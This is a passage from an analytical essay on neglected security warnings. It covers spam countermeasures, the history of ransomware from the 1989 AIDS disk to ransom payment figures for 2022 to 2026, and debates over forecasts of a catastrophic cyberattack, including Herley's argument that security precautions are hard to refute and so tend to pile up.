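Measured by the amount of spam sent, the forecast failed badly. IronPort, an email security company, counted 35 billion spam messages a day in June 2005 and 55 billion a year later, after Gates's deadline had passed. The Internet Society's timeline, citing the security company Symantec, puts spam at 88 per cent of all email in 2010. But security forecasts need a stated measure as well as a date, and Gates had not said what "solved" meant. In a 2008 update to *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Spam*, Templeton (2003) reported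 that filters had become much better and that many people had relatively clean mailboxes. If the forecast was about what people saw in their inboxes, it was only a few years early, although the improvement had nothing to do with payments.

The US Congress had passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, a month before Gates spoke. The Act allowed unsolicited advertising if the sender gave honest details and honoured requests to stop, and it overrode most stricter state laws. Its reliance on such requests was odd, because Hambridge and Lunde had described tests in 1999 in which people asked spammers to remove email addresses that nobody had ever used. In more than 80 per cent of cases, the addresses then received a deluge of spam. The Federal Trade Commission declined in 2004 to create a national do-not-email list, partly because spammers might use it to find addresses.

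Prosecutors convicted some spammers, but the first to be convicted under the act received probation and a $10,000 fine. Templeton concluded in 2008 that spam laws had done little to reduce spam, because much of the business had moved abroad and to botnets.

### Filters, sender checks and banks

Filters had the great advantage that one receiver could install them without waiting for anybody else. The most influential kind learned from examples. Heckerman, Horvitz and colleagues described this approach in the 1990s in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a word appears in 20 per cent of spam but only 1 per cent of real mail. A message containing that word is 20 times as likely to be spam as not, a probability of about 95 per cent. If it also contains a word that is five times as common in spam, the odds rise to 100 to 1, assuming the two words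 occur independently. Heckerman and colleagues also treated losing a real message as more harmful than letting an advertisement through.

Research on filters moved slowly, partly because scientists could not share people's private mail. Brunton, in *Spam*, describes how some researchers tested filters on their own inboxes or on messages from a linguistics mailing list, which made the filters look better than they were. The first large public collection of real office mail appeared in 2003, when US regulators investigating the energy company Enron released 619,446 messages from 158 employees. These messages were hard to use because researchers often could not tell whether a stock tip or a religious mailing was unwanted.

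Mail operators also shared blacklists of machines that sent spam, starting with Paul Vixie's Realtime Blackhole List in 1997. Over several years this pressure persuaded most operators to close their relays. According to Kanich and colleagues, blacklists also drove spammers to build large botnets, because hijacked personal computers sent mail from addresses that nobody had blocked. IronPort estimated in 2006 that 80 per cent of spam came from such machines. In March 2011 companies and governments took down Rustock, the largest known botnet, which could send 30 billion messages a day.

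Checks on senders' identity took much longer. In July 1974, RFC authors were discussing how to verify who had sent a message, according to Word to the Wise's *Email History through RFCs*. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which lets a domain's owner publish a list of the machines allowed to send its mail, dates from 2003. Later standards added digital signatures and instructions for handling mail that fails the checks. Google and Yahoo began requiring all of these from bulk senders only in 2024. The checks make forgery harder, but a spammer can still pass them all by registering a new domain.

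Banks were the weakest point in the spam business. For *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011), researchers collected three months of spam and placed more than 100 orders with the sellers it advertised. Boing Boing's *How spam works* (2011) reproduces the path of one order, in which a payment site with a server in Turkey took the card details, a bank in Azerbaijan received the money, and a supplier in Chennai posted the goods. The researchers traced 76 orders to 13 banks, three of which served the sellers behind about 95 per cent of the spam for drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software.

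A spammer can replace a web address within minutes, but persuading a new bank to accept card payments takes much longer. According to Discover's *How to stop spammers*, the researchers suggested that card networks could refuse to settle payments to known spammers' banks, as they already did for some online gambling. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that the parent company of a Latvian bank had dropped one customer, but cautioned that closing the banks would not end spam, much of which sells nothing directly. In a 2012 follow-up, *Priceless*, some of the same researchers found that complaints from brand owners led card networks to shut down sellers' accounts, which the sellers struggled to replace.

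Kaspersky, a Russian security company, put spam at about 47 per cent of the world's email in 2024. Vendors count different streams of mail, so the drop from Symantec's 88 per cent is only approximate, but it is too large to come only from differences in method. Email providers keep most of the remaining spam out of users' inboxes.

### The cost to small mail operators

The defences also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Templeton wrote in 2003 that almost everybody who ran a mail server seemed to have a story about being blacklisted and trying to get off the list. Some blacklists covered whole internet providers or even countries. AOL once blocked Harvard's acceptance letters because they looked like a bulk mailing. The company Habeas made a business of helping legitimate mailing lists get past the filters.

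By 2008 many providers had stopped home computers from sending mail directly, which slowed botnets but also blocked people who wanted to run their own servers. Large providers judge a new server partly by its sending record, and a small server sends too little mail to build one quickly. Carlos Fenollosa, an engineer who had run a personal mail server since 1999, gave it up in 2022 because large providers kept rejecting its messages or hiding them in spam folders. These measures made email safer for most users, but they favoured a few companies that handle very large volumes of mail.

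### What an earlier response could have changed

In 1975 spam deserved its low priority. There was no commercial traffic, and Postel's refusal list would not have stopped a sender who could switch machines. But by the early 1990s the US government was opening the network to business, so the rule that had stopped Thuerk was about to disappear. Palme and then Dwork and Naor had already explained why bulk mail would be attractive, and each year added more servers that would later need changing. It would have been right to call spam urgent in about 1992, but the warning was neglected.

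Two cheap measures were available. Software makers could have switched off open relaying by default, which Sendmail, the most common mail program, did only in 1998. SPF could also have come earlier, because it needs little more than a public list in the internet's directory of domain names, which had existed since 1984. Neither measure would have stopped botnets or spammers with their own domains, but together they would probably have made the spam of the late 1990s more expensive to send and easier to trace. If an earlier start had cut the annual cost of spam, which Rao and Reiley put at $20 billion, by even 5 per cent, it would have saved $1 billion a year.

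Dwork and Naor's puzzles are harder to judge. Rustock had roughly a million computers, so with a ten-second puzzle it could have sent at most about 8.6 billion messages a day, a cut of around 70 per cent. Criminals would have paid nothing for the computing, and owners of slow machines would have waited longer, a problem that *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* later reduced but did not remove. Templeton, who had proposed a similar charge in 1995 and then rejected it, saw no way to begin, because nobody can demand stamps on email until most senders attach them. That objection would have been weaker in 1992, when there were far fewer senders.

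Learning filters could not have come much earlier, since they need a supply of spam to learn from. But pressure on the banks that handled spammers' payments could have started sooner. Spammers already took credit cards in the late 1990s, so researchers could have placed test orders then to identify those banks, but the study that did so came in 2011.

An earlier response would have had drawbacks too. Templeton valued a mail system in which anybody could write to anybody, cheaply and anonymously, and strict rules in 1992 might have slowed the spread of email. Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm that would have done.

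## Ransomware: described in 1996, widespread after 2013

Ransomware makes a victim's files unusable until the victim pays. Two cryptographers described its modern form in 1996 and built a working example, but criminals did not use it on a large scale until 2013. Their warning was far more specific than the early ones about spam, because they explained how the attack would work and how to recover from it, but they too gave no date for the threat.

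### The AIDS disk

Somebody had already tried a crude version in December 1989, when computer users in Europe, Africa and elsewhere received a floppy disk by post that offered information about AIDS. Tom's Hardware's *The first-ever ransomware dropped 35 years ago disguised as a floppy* puts the number of recipients at about 20,000. The program on the disk counted restarts, and after about 90 it scrambled the names of the files, hid them and filled the computer's remaining disk space. It then displayed a demand for $189 or $378, to be sent to a post office box in Panama, to renew a "software lease".

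Jim Bates, a programmer who analysed the disk for Virus Bulletin (1990), found that its program changed the names of files but not their contents. The changes followed a table inside the program, so anyone with a copy could reverse them. Within weeks, Bates released free tools that did so. In its editorial, the magazine advised readers to distrust unsolicited disks, protect their mailing lists and not rely on software that recognises only known viruses. This was sensible advice given how the disk had arrived, but it did not cover what a better-designed successor might do.

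Police arrested Joseph Popp, an American zoologist, in February 1990 on a charge of blackmail. The FBI had information that Popp was ready to post another two million disks, according to Virus Bulletin's March 1990 issue. Popp's lawyer said the disks were meant to raise money for AIDS research. A court later found Popp unfit to stand trial.

### What public-key encryption changed

In *Cryptovirology* (1996), Adam Young of Columbia University and Moti Yung of IBM asked whether a better program could avoid the weakness that Bates had used. They started from the fact that a victim can read everything a virus contains, so if the virus holds the key that unlocks the files, the victim can take it out and use it. If the virus destroys the files without keeping a key, its author cannot restore them either and has nothing to sell.

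Public-key encryption gets around this because it uses a pair of keys. Anyone can lock data with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. The virus carries the public key, and its author keeps the private one. Since public-key encryption is slow, Young and Yung combined it with the ordinary kind:

1. The virus creates a random key on the victim's computer and encrypts the files with it.
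2. It encrypts the random key with the public key and erases the original.
3. It shows the victim the encrypted key and tells them how to contact the attacker.
4. The victim sends the encrypted key with the ransom, and the attacker unlocks it and sends it back.

Each victim has a different random key, so a victim who pays cannot help the others. Young and Yung tested the idea with a Macintosh virus smaller than 7 kilobytes that finished its attack in 12 seconds.

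Young and Yung's proof that the victim cannot recover the files assumes no backup exists. Someone with a recent copy can clean the computer, restore the files and ignore the demand. Young and Yung therefore recommended frequent backups, along with anti-virus tools and closer control over which programs could use encryption.

Young and Yung were much vaguer about the money. In their basic attack, the screen shows the attacker's phone number, which would have helped police trace them. They foresaw electronic money, which hardly existed at the time, but mainly as something a virus could find on the victim's disk, encrypt and hold until the owner handed over half.

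### How people received the warning

Young and Yung lectured on the attack and expanded their work into a book, *Malicious Cryptography*, in 2004. They described the response in *Cryptovirology: The Birth, Neglect, and Explosion of Ransomware* (Young and Yung, 2017). Some listeners agreed that the threat was real. Others said that the attack gave a criminal no more than deleting the hard drive would, or that no victim would ever pay. An expert on computer viruses reviewed the book and found it of "little practical use", which Young and Yung took as telling the public not to worry about ransomware.

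Young and Yung have a stake in this story because it credits them with foresight, and the original review is milder than their account of it. The review is almost certainly Slade (2004), which concluded that *Malicious Cryptography* had "some interesting points that should be examined, but little of practical use" for people who study viruses. Slade mostly complained about muddled writing and invented jargon. Slade called the extortion idea academically interesting, with perhaps "a few practical details to be worked out", and doubted the book's assumptions about payoffs in a related attack.

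Other reviewers liked the book. Times Higher Education's *It takes a cryptovirus to fight one* (2004) recommended it and took the threat seriously. Bradley's *Book Review* (2004), written for a general website, called it a cutting-edge look at new threats. None of the three reviewers estimated when such attacks might become common. The evidence therefore supports Young and Yung's claim that they met scepticism more clearly than their claim that experts dismissed them.

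Slade also predicted that criminals who tried to write encryption software would probably release programs full of bugs, because writing it properly is painstaking work. This held up for years. Bajpai, Sood and Enbody, in *A Key-Management-Based Taxonomy for Ransomware*, examined 25 samples and found poor cryptography as late as 2018. JigSaw contained its own key, just as the AIDS disk had contained its table, and CryptoDefense left the private key on the victim's machine.

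### What criminals still lacked

Encryption cannot have been the main obstacle. Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* dates the GpCode program's use of public-key encryption to 2010 or 2011, and attempts in earlier versions began in 2006. Criminals therefore had the technique for several years before 2013, when CryptoLocker became the first program to make it a mass business.

Extortionists lacked a safe way to collect money. From about 2007, simpler programs called blockers covered the screen with a window that would not close, and some told the victim to pay by sending a text message to a premium-rate number. Many victims paid because the sums were small, although a fairly skilled user could remove the program without paying. But phone companies can shut off premium numbers, and banks can stop handling a merchant's card payments, as spammers had found. In 2011 a crackdown on card payments largely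 ended a similar fraud that sold fake anti-virus software. Online currencies such as e-gold and Liberty Reserve were run by companies, and US authorities eventually prosecuted both.

Bitcoin, which began in 2009, has no company that can refuse a payment. It is not fully anonymous, because anyone can see the transactions, but a criminal abroad can receive large sums without giving a name to a bank. According to Kaspersky, digital currencies were common enough by 2015 that attackers no longer feared being traced through payments.

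Victims also became easier to reach. Popp needed envelopes, stamps and mailing lists. When Young and Yung began their work, a typical home computer connected to the internet only when its owner dialled in. By 2013 most computers were online all the time, and botnets built for spam could send a malicious attachment to millions of people.

The last factor was a division of labour. By 2016 programmers were renting out their ransomware for a share of the proceeds, a model called ransomware as a service, and one program came with a "lifetime licence". Others sold access to networks they had broken into. Together, these services let people run an extortion business without knowing how to write a virus or break into a company.

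### From CryptoLocker to Colonial Pipeline

CryptoLocker spread through spam in late 2013 and accepted ransoms in Bitcoin. The US Justice Department said in 2014 that it had infected more than 234,000 computers, and cited an estimate that victims paid over $27 million in its first two months. Police and security companies then took down the botnet that distributed it, but imitators followed. Kaspersky recorded 5.5 times as many attempted infections with file-encrypting programs in 2015 as in the year before. In 2016 a Los Angeles hospital, Hollywood Presbyterian, paid $17,000 to get its systems back.

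WannaCry, in May 2017, needed no attachment, because it copied itself between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Young and Yung, relying on a Reuters report from the time, counted more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries. Kaspersky gives more than 500,000 devices and $4 billion in damage. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransoms, so the harm was vastly greater than the criminals' income, as it was with spam. (NotPetya, which followed within two months, only looked like ransomware, and paying could not restore the files.)

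Gangs soon concentrated on organisations that could not easily stop working. Ransomware hit more than 170 local government bodies in the United States in 2019. In May 2021 the gang DarkSide broke into Colonial Pipeline's network through an old remote-access account with no second login check. The company's pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US east coast. Colonial shut it for about five days, and drivers emptied petrol stations. The company paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, and the US government later recovered most of the bitcoin.

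### Payments and victims, 2024 to 2026

The most widely used totals for ransomware payments come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Its first estimates are usually too low because it later identifies more criminals' accounts. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* reported that the company had raised its 2022 figure by 24 per cent.

| Year | Ransoms paid, first estimate | Ransoms paid, later estimate | Share of victims paying |
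|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $460 million | $567 million | 79% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion | 72% |
| 2024 | $814 million | $892 million | about 63% |
| 2025 | $820 million | expected to reach about $900 million | 28% |

The payment rates come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and the revised totals come from The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. TRM Labs, another tracing company, also independently estimated 2025 ransoms at about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026). Ransom income has therefore been roughly flat for two years and well below its 2023 peak.

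Ransomware attacks have increased. Freed (2025), in *More Ransomware Attacks but Less Ransom Payments in 2024*, counted 4,634 in 2024, up slightly from 4,400 in 2023. Gangs claimed 50 per cent more victims in 2025 than in 2024, and the third quarter of 2026 set a record. The security company Check Point counted 2,830 victims that quarter, according to Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*. Another company, Comparitech, counted 2,627, up 61 per cent from a year earlier, as Coker (2026) reported in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*.

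These counts rely heavily on what criminals post on their own websites. Victims had confirmed only 247 of Comparitech's 2,627 cases. Gangs also mostly list victims who have not paid, so the lists grow when fewer victims pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same. But this cannot explain much of the latest rise. Coveware, a company that negotiates with gangs, found that 23 per cent of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025). A year later the share was a little over 20 per cent, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). That change would lengthen the lists by only about 3 per cent.

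Coveware's estimate of the share of victims who pay was already 28 per cent in early 2024, when Chainalysis's was more than twice as high. The two companies are clearly measuring different things, so the sudden drop in Chainalysis's estimate for 2025 may be partly due to its method. Both estimates have fallen, though, and both now show most victims refusing to pay.

In Coveware's ransomware cases from the third quarter of 2026, the median payment was $400,000 and the average was just over $1 million. Ransoms are only part of the cost. The casino company MGM refused to pay in 2023 and estimated its damages at more than $100 million.

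### Whether the low priority was reasonable

Young and Yung blame the delay on "reactive security", the habit of waiting for an attack before preparing for it. They have a point that the objections were weak. The claim that the attack was no better than deleting the disk was wrong because, as the 1996 paper had explained, the attacker could sell the files back. The objection that no victim would pay was a guess, which the blockers had disproved by 2010.

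Yet the low priority was mostly reasonable for about fifteen years. A security specialist writing for the software company Ivanti could not recall one case of ransomware among nearly 800 customers between 1996 and 2005. This evidence comes from memory, and customers who paid for security services were probably better protected than most. Still, 800 customers over nine years make up to 7,200 customer-years. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* trials, its rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here gives about 0.04 per cent a year. If an attack would have cost a company $500,000, it was worth spending at most about $200 a year to prevent.

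That sum leaves out later years, when the danger could rise. But most organisations could set up the main defence, backups that an attacker cannot reach, in weeks or months. Ransomware therefore resembled the attack with the one-month repair in the invented example at the start, and waiting was fine as long as somebody watched for the right sign.

The best sign that ransomware would spread was a payment method that criminals could rely on and no company could shut down. Silk Road, an online drug market that opened in 2011, showed that strangers would make illegal purchases in Bitcoin. By then GpCode had shown that criminals could use public-key encryption, and blockers had shown that victims paid. Someone who remembered Young and Yung's paper could have put these facts together in 2012, a year before CryptoLocker, and ranked ransomware higher. Few people could be blamed for missing this,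 since it meant connecting a drug market to a cryptography paper.

After CryptoLocker made ransomware a present threat in 2013, organisations no longer had that excuse. They had more than three years to prepare for WannaCry, yet many had not installed a free update released two months before the attack. So "neglected warning" fits the years after 2013 better than the period that Young and Yung complain about.

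### Whether backups were cheap enough to buy anyway

Organisations had reason to keep backups whether or not they expected ransomware, because disks fail, buildings burn and employees delete things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 3 per cent chance each year of losing its data in one of these ways, at a cost of $500,000. Its expected loss is $15,000 a year, so a backup system costing $10,000 pays for itself even if the company is never attacked with ransomware.

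Ordinary backups, however, often fail against ransomware. Bajpai and colleagues point out that backups may be missing, incomplete or out of date, and that some ransomware finds and encrypts backups on the network. The company needs an extra copy that is disconnected from its network. If that copy costs another $2,000 a year and adds little protection against fires and failed disks, it is worthwhile only if the chance of a ransomware attack is at least 0.4 per cent a year. That is ten times the upper limit that the Ivanti specialist's experience suggests for 1996 to 2005. So ordinary backups were worth having all along, but the disconnected copy probably became worthwhile for most companies only once criminals had started to use ransomware widely.

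Their other main proposal, to control access to encryption tools, would have been harder to adopt because the same tools protect passwords, bank transactions and private messages. They correctly warned that building strong encryption into operating systems would help virus writers, and many later malicious programs used the encryption functions that came with Windows. A milder form of the idea, in which some anti-virus programs now treat a request to use these functions as a warning sign, has worked better.

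An attack can do harm even when the victim has good backups. San Francisco's transport agency restored more than 2,000 computers itself after a 2016 ransomware attack and did not pay the $70,000 demanded. Hancock Health, an Indiana hospital group, paid $55,000 in 2018 because a snowstorm was coming during a bad flu season and it had no time to rebuild its systems. Colonial Pipeline paid for a decryption tool but reportedly found it so slow that it kept restoring from its own backups.

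Since about 2019, gangs have also copied files before encrypting them and threatened to publish the copies, and some now skip the encryption. Backups don't prevent publication. In a chapter of their 2004 book, Young and Yung had already described this danger, imagining infected machines that would disclose sensitive data if anyone removed the virus. Slade had doubted the same chapter's assumptions about payoffs.

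Slade's doubts look stronger now than they did a few years ago. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 per cent of the more than 100 organisations whose data the gang Clop stole in 2021 paid. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15 per cent of victims whose data was stolen but who kept access to it paid, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). A victim cannot check that a gang has deleted its copy. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid for a promise of deletion after an attack in June 2026, and the gang then began listing MIP's clients on its website to extort them as well.

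## Warnings of a catastrophic cyberattack, and why they are hard to refute

Officials and security specialists have been forecasting a catastrophic cyberattack, one that would cripple a whole country, since the early 1990s, and they still disagree about whether the forecast was sound. Early warnings about spam and ransomware could be settled because both became present threats that people could count.

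### From Schwartau to Panetta

Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, told a committee of the US Congress in 1991 that badly protected computers were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen", a reference to Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in 1941. His biographical note in *My Unusual, Unexpected, and Unpredictable IW Journey, 1988-2021* credits him with coining the phrase. A collection of old predictions at Elon University has a 1995 example from Ronald Gove of the contractor Science Applications International, who thought a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience were enough to do a lot of damage. Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf* is therefore wrong to date the earliest public use to June 1996, when the CIA's director, John Deutch, warned of cyberattacks in these terms.

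The forecasts became more detailed but never included a date. The futurist Alvin Toffler predicted in 1994 that terrorists or hostile states would be able to shut down the whole US banking system from abroad. The computer scientist Peter Neumann told a US Senate hearing in 1998 that coordinated attacks might cripple several national infrastructures at once, and that people might not take the danger seriously until something on the scale of Chernobyl happened.

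Leon Panetta, then US Defense Secretary, gave the best-known warning of a catastrophic cyberattack in October 2012. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012), a speech to business executives, he said attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He said several such attacks at once, combined with a physical one, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor". The incidents he cited as evidence were smaller. A virus called Shamoon had just ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and intruders had got into some of the control systems that run American infrastructure. According to Garamone (2012), in *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense*, Panetta had already used the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" many times, including to Congress.

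The warning attracted funding more easily than legislation. The Defense Department was spending over $3 billion a year on cybersecurity, roughly half a per cent of its budget, and much of that went toward dealing with intrusions that were already happening. Panetta also wanted Congress to pass a bill setting basic standards for power, water and gas companies. The bill failed in the Senate the following month, and President Obama then ordered NIST to write voluntary standards.

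Panetta told Congress to act now but gave neither a probability of attack nor an estimate of how long the defences would take. He could have justified the urgency by pointing out that utilities keep control equipment for decades, so a country that waits for the first big attack before replacing it will wait a long time for protection.

### What the critics said

As early as 1998, *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, objected that the menacing scenarios were still only scenarios. Brito and Watkins, researchers at the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, went through the evidence piece by piece in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011). They saw a case of threat inflation, in which officials and contractors stir up more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify, and compared it to the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war.

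Brito and Watkins criticized a 2008 report by a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The report said that America was losing a battle in cyberspace and noted that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins replied that probing a network is like trying a doorknob, and that the number of attempts does not show how likely a successful attack on the power grid is.

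Another was *Cyber War* (2010), by the former White House adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake. They described refinery explosions, clouds of chlorine gas, colliding airliners, a national blackout and several thousand dead, and said that several countries could do all this "today, in fifteen minutes". As evidence that hackers could bring down a grid, they suggested that a computer worm had contributed to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, and that criminals had caused a blackout in Brazil in 2007. Official investigators had found no malicious software behind the 2003 blackout, and three separate inquiries traced the Brazilian one to soot and dust on power-line insulators.

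Most of the attacks that Clarke and Knake could document had only flooded websites with traffic. They suggested that nothing worse had happened because Russia was probably saving its best weapons for a war with NATO. That may be true, but it means the absence of serious attacks cannot count against their theory.

Brito and Watkins did accept one case. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, had damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and anyone could examine its code. They thought it proved that such weapons were possible but did not show how likely anyone was to use them on a power grid. This is fair, though their standard is hard for forecasters to meet because the best evidence about foreign intruders is usually secret. Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* argued that their conclusions were wrong.

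Thomas Rid, then at King's College London, argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that an act of war must be potentially lethal, force an opponent to do something, and serve a political purpose. No known cyberattack met all three conditions, and Rid classed every one as sabotage, espionage or subversion. This is a persuasive case against calling the attacks war, but it matters less to anyone deciding a budget, because sabotage can also be ruinous.

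Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, assumed for the sake of argument that the forecast attack would happen and asked what would follow. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), which became a journal article in 2013, he compared the forecasters' scenarios with air forces' theories of bombing in the 1920s. Those theorists expected bombing to cause panic and paralysis because modern economies were so interconnected. Yet Britain, Germany and Italy all generated more electricity during the Second World War than before it. Within a day of the atomic bombing, people in Hiroshima had restored power to some areas, and employees of the city's twelve banks had gathered in one branch and begun making payments.

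Research on peacetime disasters supports the same conclusion. The 2003 blackout left 50 million people without power for up to two days and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion. But a sociologist in New York saw no panic or rise in crime, and residents directed traffic at most junctions. On 11 September 2001, nearly half a million people left Lower Manhattan in an unplanned evacuation.

Lawson has strong evidence against the idea that society would fall apart, but weaker evidence on deaths, because people can die in a blackout even if they behave admirably. Lawson cited a count of at most eleven deaths from the 2003 blackout, but public health researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. Texas counted 246 deaths from a winter storm in February 2021 that left millions of homes without power, some for days. Nobody has good evidence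 on a blackout that covers a large country for weeks.

The critics also argued that the warnings did harm. Meinel (2006), in *Hoaxers, Hackers, and Policymakers*, claimed that talk of an electronic Pearl Harbor led the FBI to move resources from terrorism to hackers before the attacks of 2001. Few people would make so strong a claim, and no one can know whether more agents working on terrorism would have found the plot. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argues that such talk also helps Russia, whose propaganda aims to make Western countries look vulnerable.

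### What has happened since

The strongest evidence against the critics comes from events after they wrote. On 23 December 2015, intruders took remote control of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 230,000 customers for one to six hours. Staff restored it by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. A second attack a year later cut power to about a fifth of Kyiv for an hour.

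NotPetya, in June 2017, did far more damage. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It then copied itself through company networks, using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, and permanently scrambled computers. Because multinational firms had offices in Ukraine, it reached the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Maersk lost up to $300 million and had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and Merck lost about $870 million. The White House's rough estimate of the total, $10 billion, equals the highest estimate for the 2003 blackout. Lawson (2019), in *Cybersecurity Discourse in the United States*, held that no cyberattack had come close to the catastrophes in the scenarios. That was still true, though by a smaller margin than in 2011.

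In 2023 Microsoft and US agencies disclosed that a Chinese state group, which Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, had entered American communications, energy, transport and water networks. In February 2024 the agencies said the group had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Most of these networks held little worth spying on, so the agencies concluded that China wanted to be able to disrupt them in a conflict. Clarke and Knake had written in 2010 that China had planted destructive programs throughout the American grid. Volt Typhoon mostly used stolen logins and ordinary administrators' tools, so these intrusions don't confirm that claim, but they make the general suspicion that China was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure much more plausible.

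On 29 December 2025, attackers tried to wreck equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and at a plant that heats almost half a million homes and businesses. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, and the heating stayed on. Five days later, according to US officials who spoke to The New York Times, an American cyberattack cut the power in Caracas while US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Power returned to most of the city within minutes.

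| What Panetta described | Closest event by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Power grid shut down across large parts of a country | Ukraine, 2015: about 230,000 customers, for up to six hours |
| Water of major cities contaminated | Norway, 2025: intruders opened a dam's valve for about four hours, and nobody was hurt |
| Trains derailed | None known |
| Cyberattacks combined with a physical attack | Ukraine, 2022, when hackers cut power during missile strikes; Caracas, 2026 |
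| Loss of life | London, 2024: delays after an extortion attack on a blood-testing company contributed to one patient's death |

Large failures now raise suspicions of an attack. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to install security fixes.

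Security software had caused a bigger failure in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Dekker (2025), in *Uncertainty in security*, points out that China, Russia and Iran escaped the direct effects because they avoid American software.

### Why precautions accumulate

A year without an attack doesn't refute a forecast that gives no date, as Herley explained in a 2016 paper on unfalsifiable claims. Most of the paper is about a less obvious consequence of the same logic, which is that it is hard to show that a precaution is unnecessary.

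No observation can show that a system will never be breached, because a breach may come tomorrow. This makes it impossible to refute the claim that a precaution is necessary for preventing breaches, since doing so would require finding a system that lacks the precaution and will never be breached. The claim that a precaution is enough by itself is easy to refute, because a single breach of a system that has it disproves the claim. New attacks can therefore give people reasons to add precautions, but no experience can show that a precaution is unnecessary.

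The weaker claim that a precaution improves security is still hard to refute. If people with and without the precaution fare equally well, its defenders can reply that the same is true of passengers on ships with and without lifeboats until a ship sinks.

Security advice used to say that every password should be random, different for each account, never written down and changed regularly. Each rule blocks a particular attack, but treating them all as necessary demands the impossible. Someone with 100 accounts, each with a random 40-bit password (about a trillion possibilities), would have to memorise 4,000 bits, plus another 525 to remember which password belongs to which account. Herley equates this to learning 1,362 digits of pi.

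Suppose a company wants to know whether it can stop requiring staff to change their passwords every 90 days. In this invented example, criminals hijack 10 in every 10,000 accounts a year without the rule and 8 with it. If the company tests each policy on 10,000 people, chance will often move either count by three or more, which is enough to hide a difference of two. It would need about 350,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. A company with too few staff for that test will keep the rule, because no one wants to be the person who dropped it just before a breach.

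Dekker, a professor and head of security at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, thinks the build-up of security controls has become dangerous in itself. New EU laws make executives personally liable for blameworthy security failures, which gives them another reason to add controls and none to remove them. Dekker expects the resulting clutter to make systems decay. The CrowdStrike failure shows that a widely used defence can do great harm, but one accident can't show that defences do more harm than good overall.

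The 90-day password rule also supplies the best reply to Herley, because it was eventually dropped. In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina studied old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts. They found that users forced to choose a new password had often just altered the old one, and that someone who knew the old one could guess the new one within five attempts for 17 per cent of accounts. NIST advised against routine changes in 2017, and Microsoft removed them from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. Nobody had proved the rule unnecessary, but evidence that it worked badly was enough once people also counted the trouble it caused. CISA's 2026 instruction to put off low-risk repairs is a similar retreat. Precautions can therefore be dropped, but usually late and only after somebody does the research.

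*Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017) argues that falsification is an outdated test of good science, in reply to Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. Meteorologists cannot run experiments on hurricanes, but they learn from careful observation and from knowing how storms work. By that standard, the forecast of attacks on power grids had some support before 2015, because engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory had wrecked a large diesel generator in a 2007 test by sending it commands over a network.

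*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) replies that each newly found flaw narrows the gap between what engineers can prove and how real systems behave. This is true, but it concerns claims that a defence is sufficient, and Herley already accepted that experience can correct those. It does not help decide which defences to remove.

Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. Otherwise, people can only rank precautions by whose assumptions sound more plausible. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about which advice to users mattered most.

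### How loss estimates mislead

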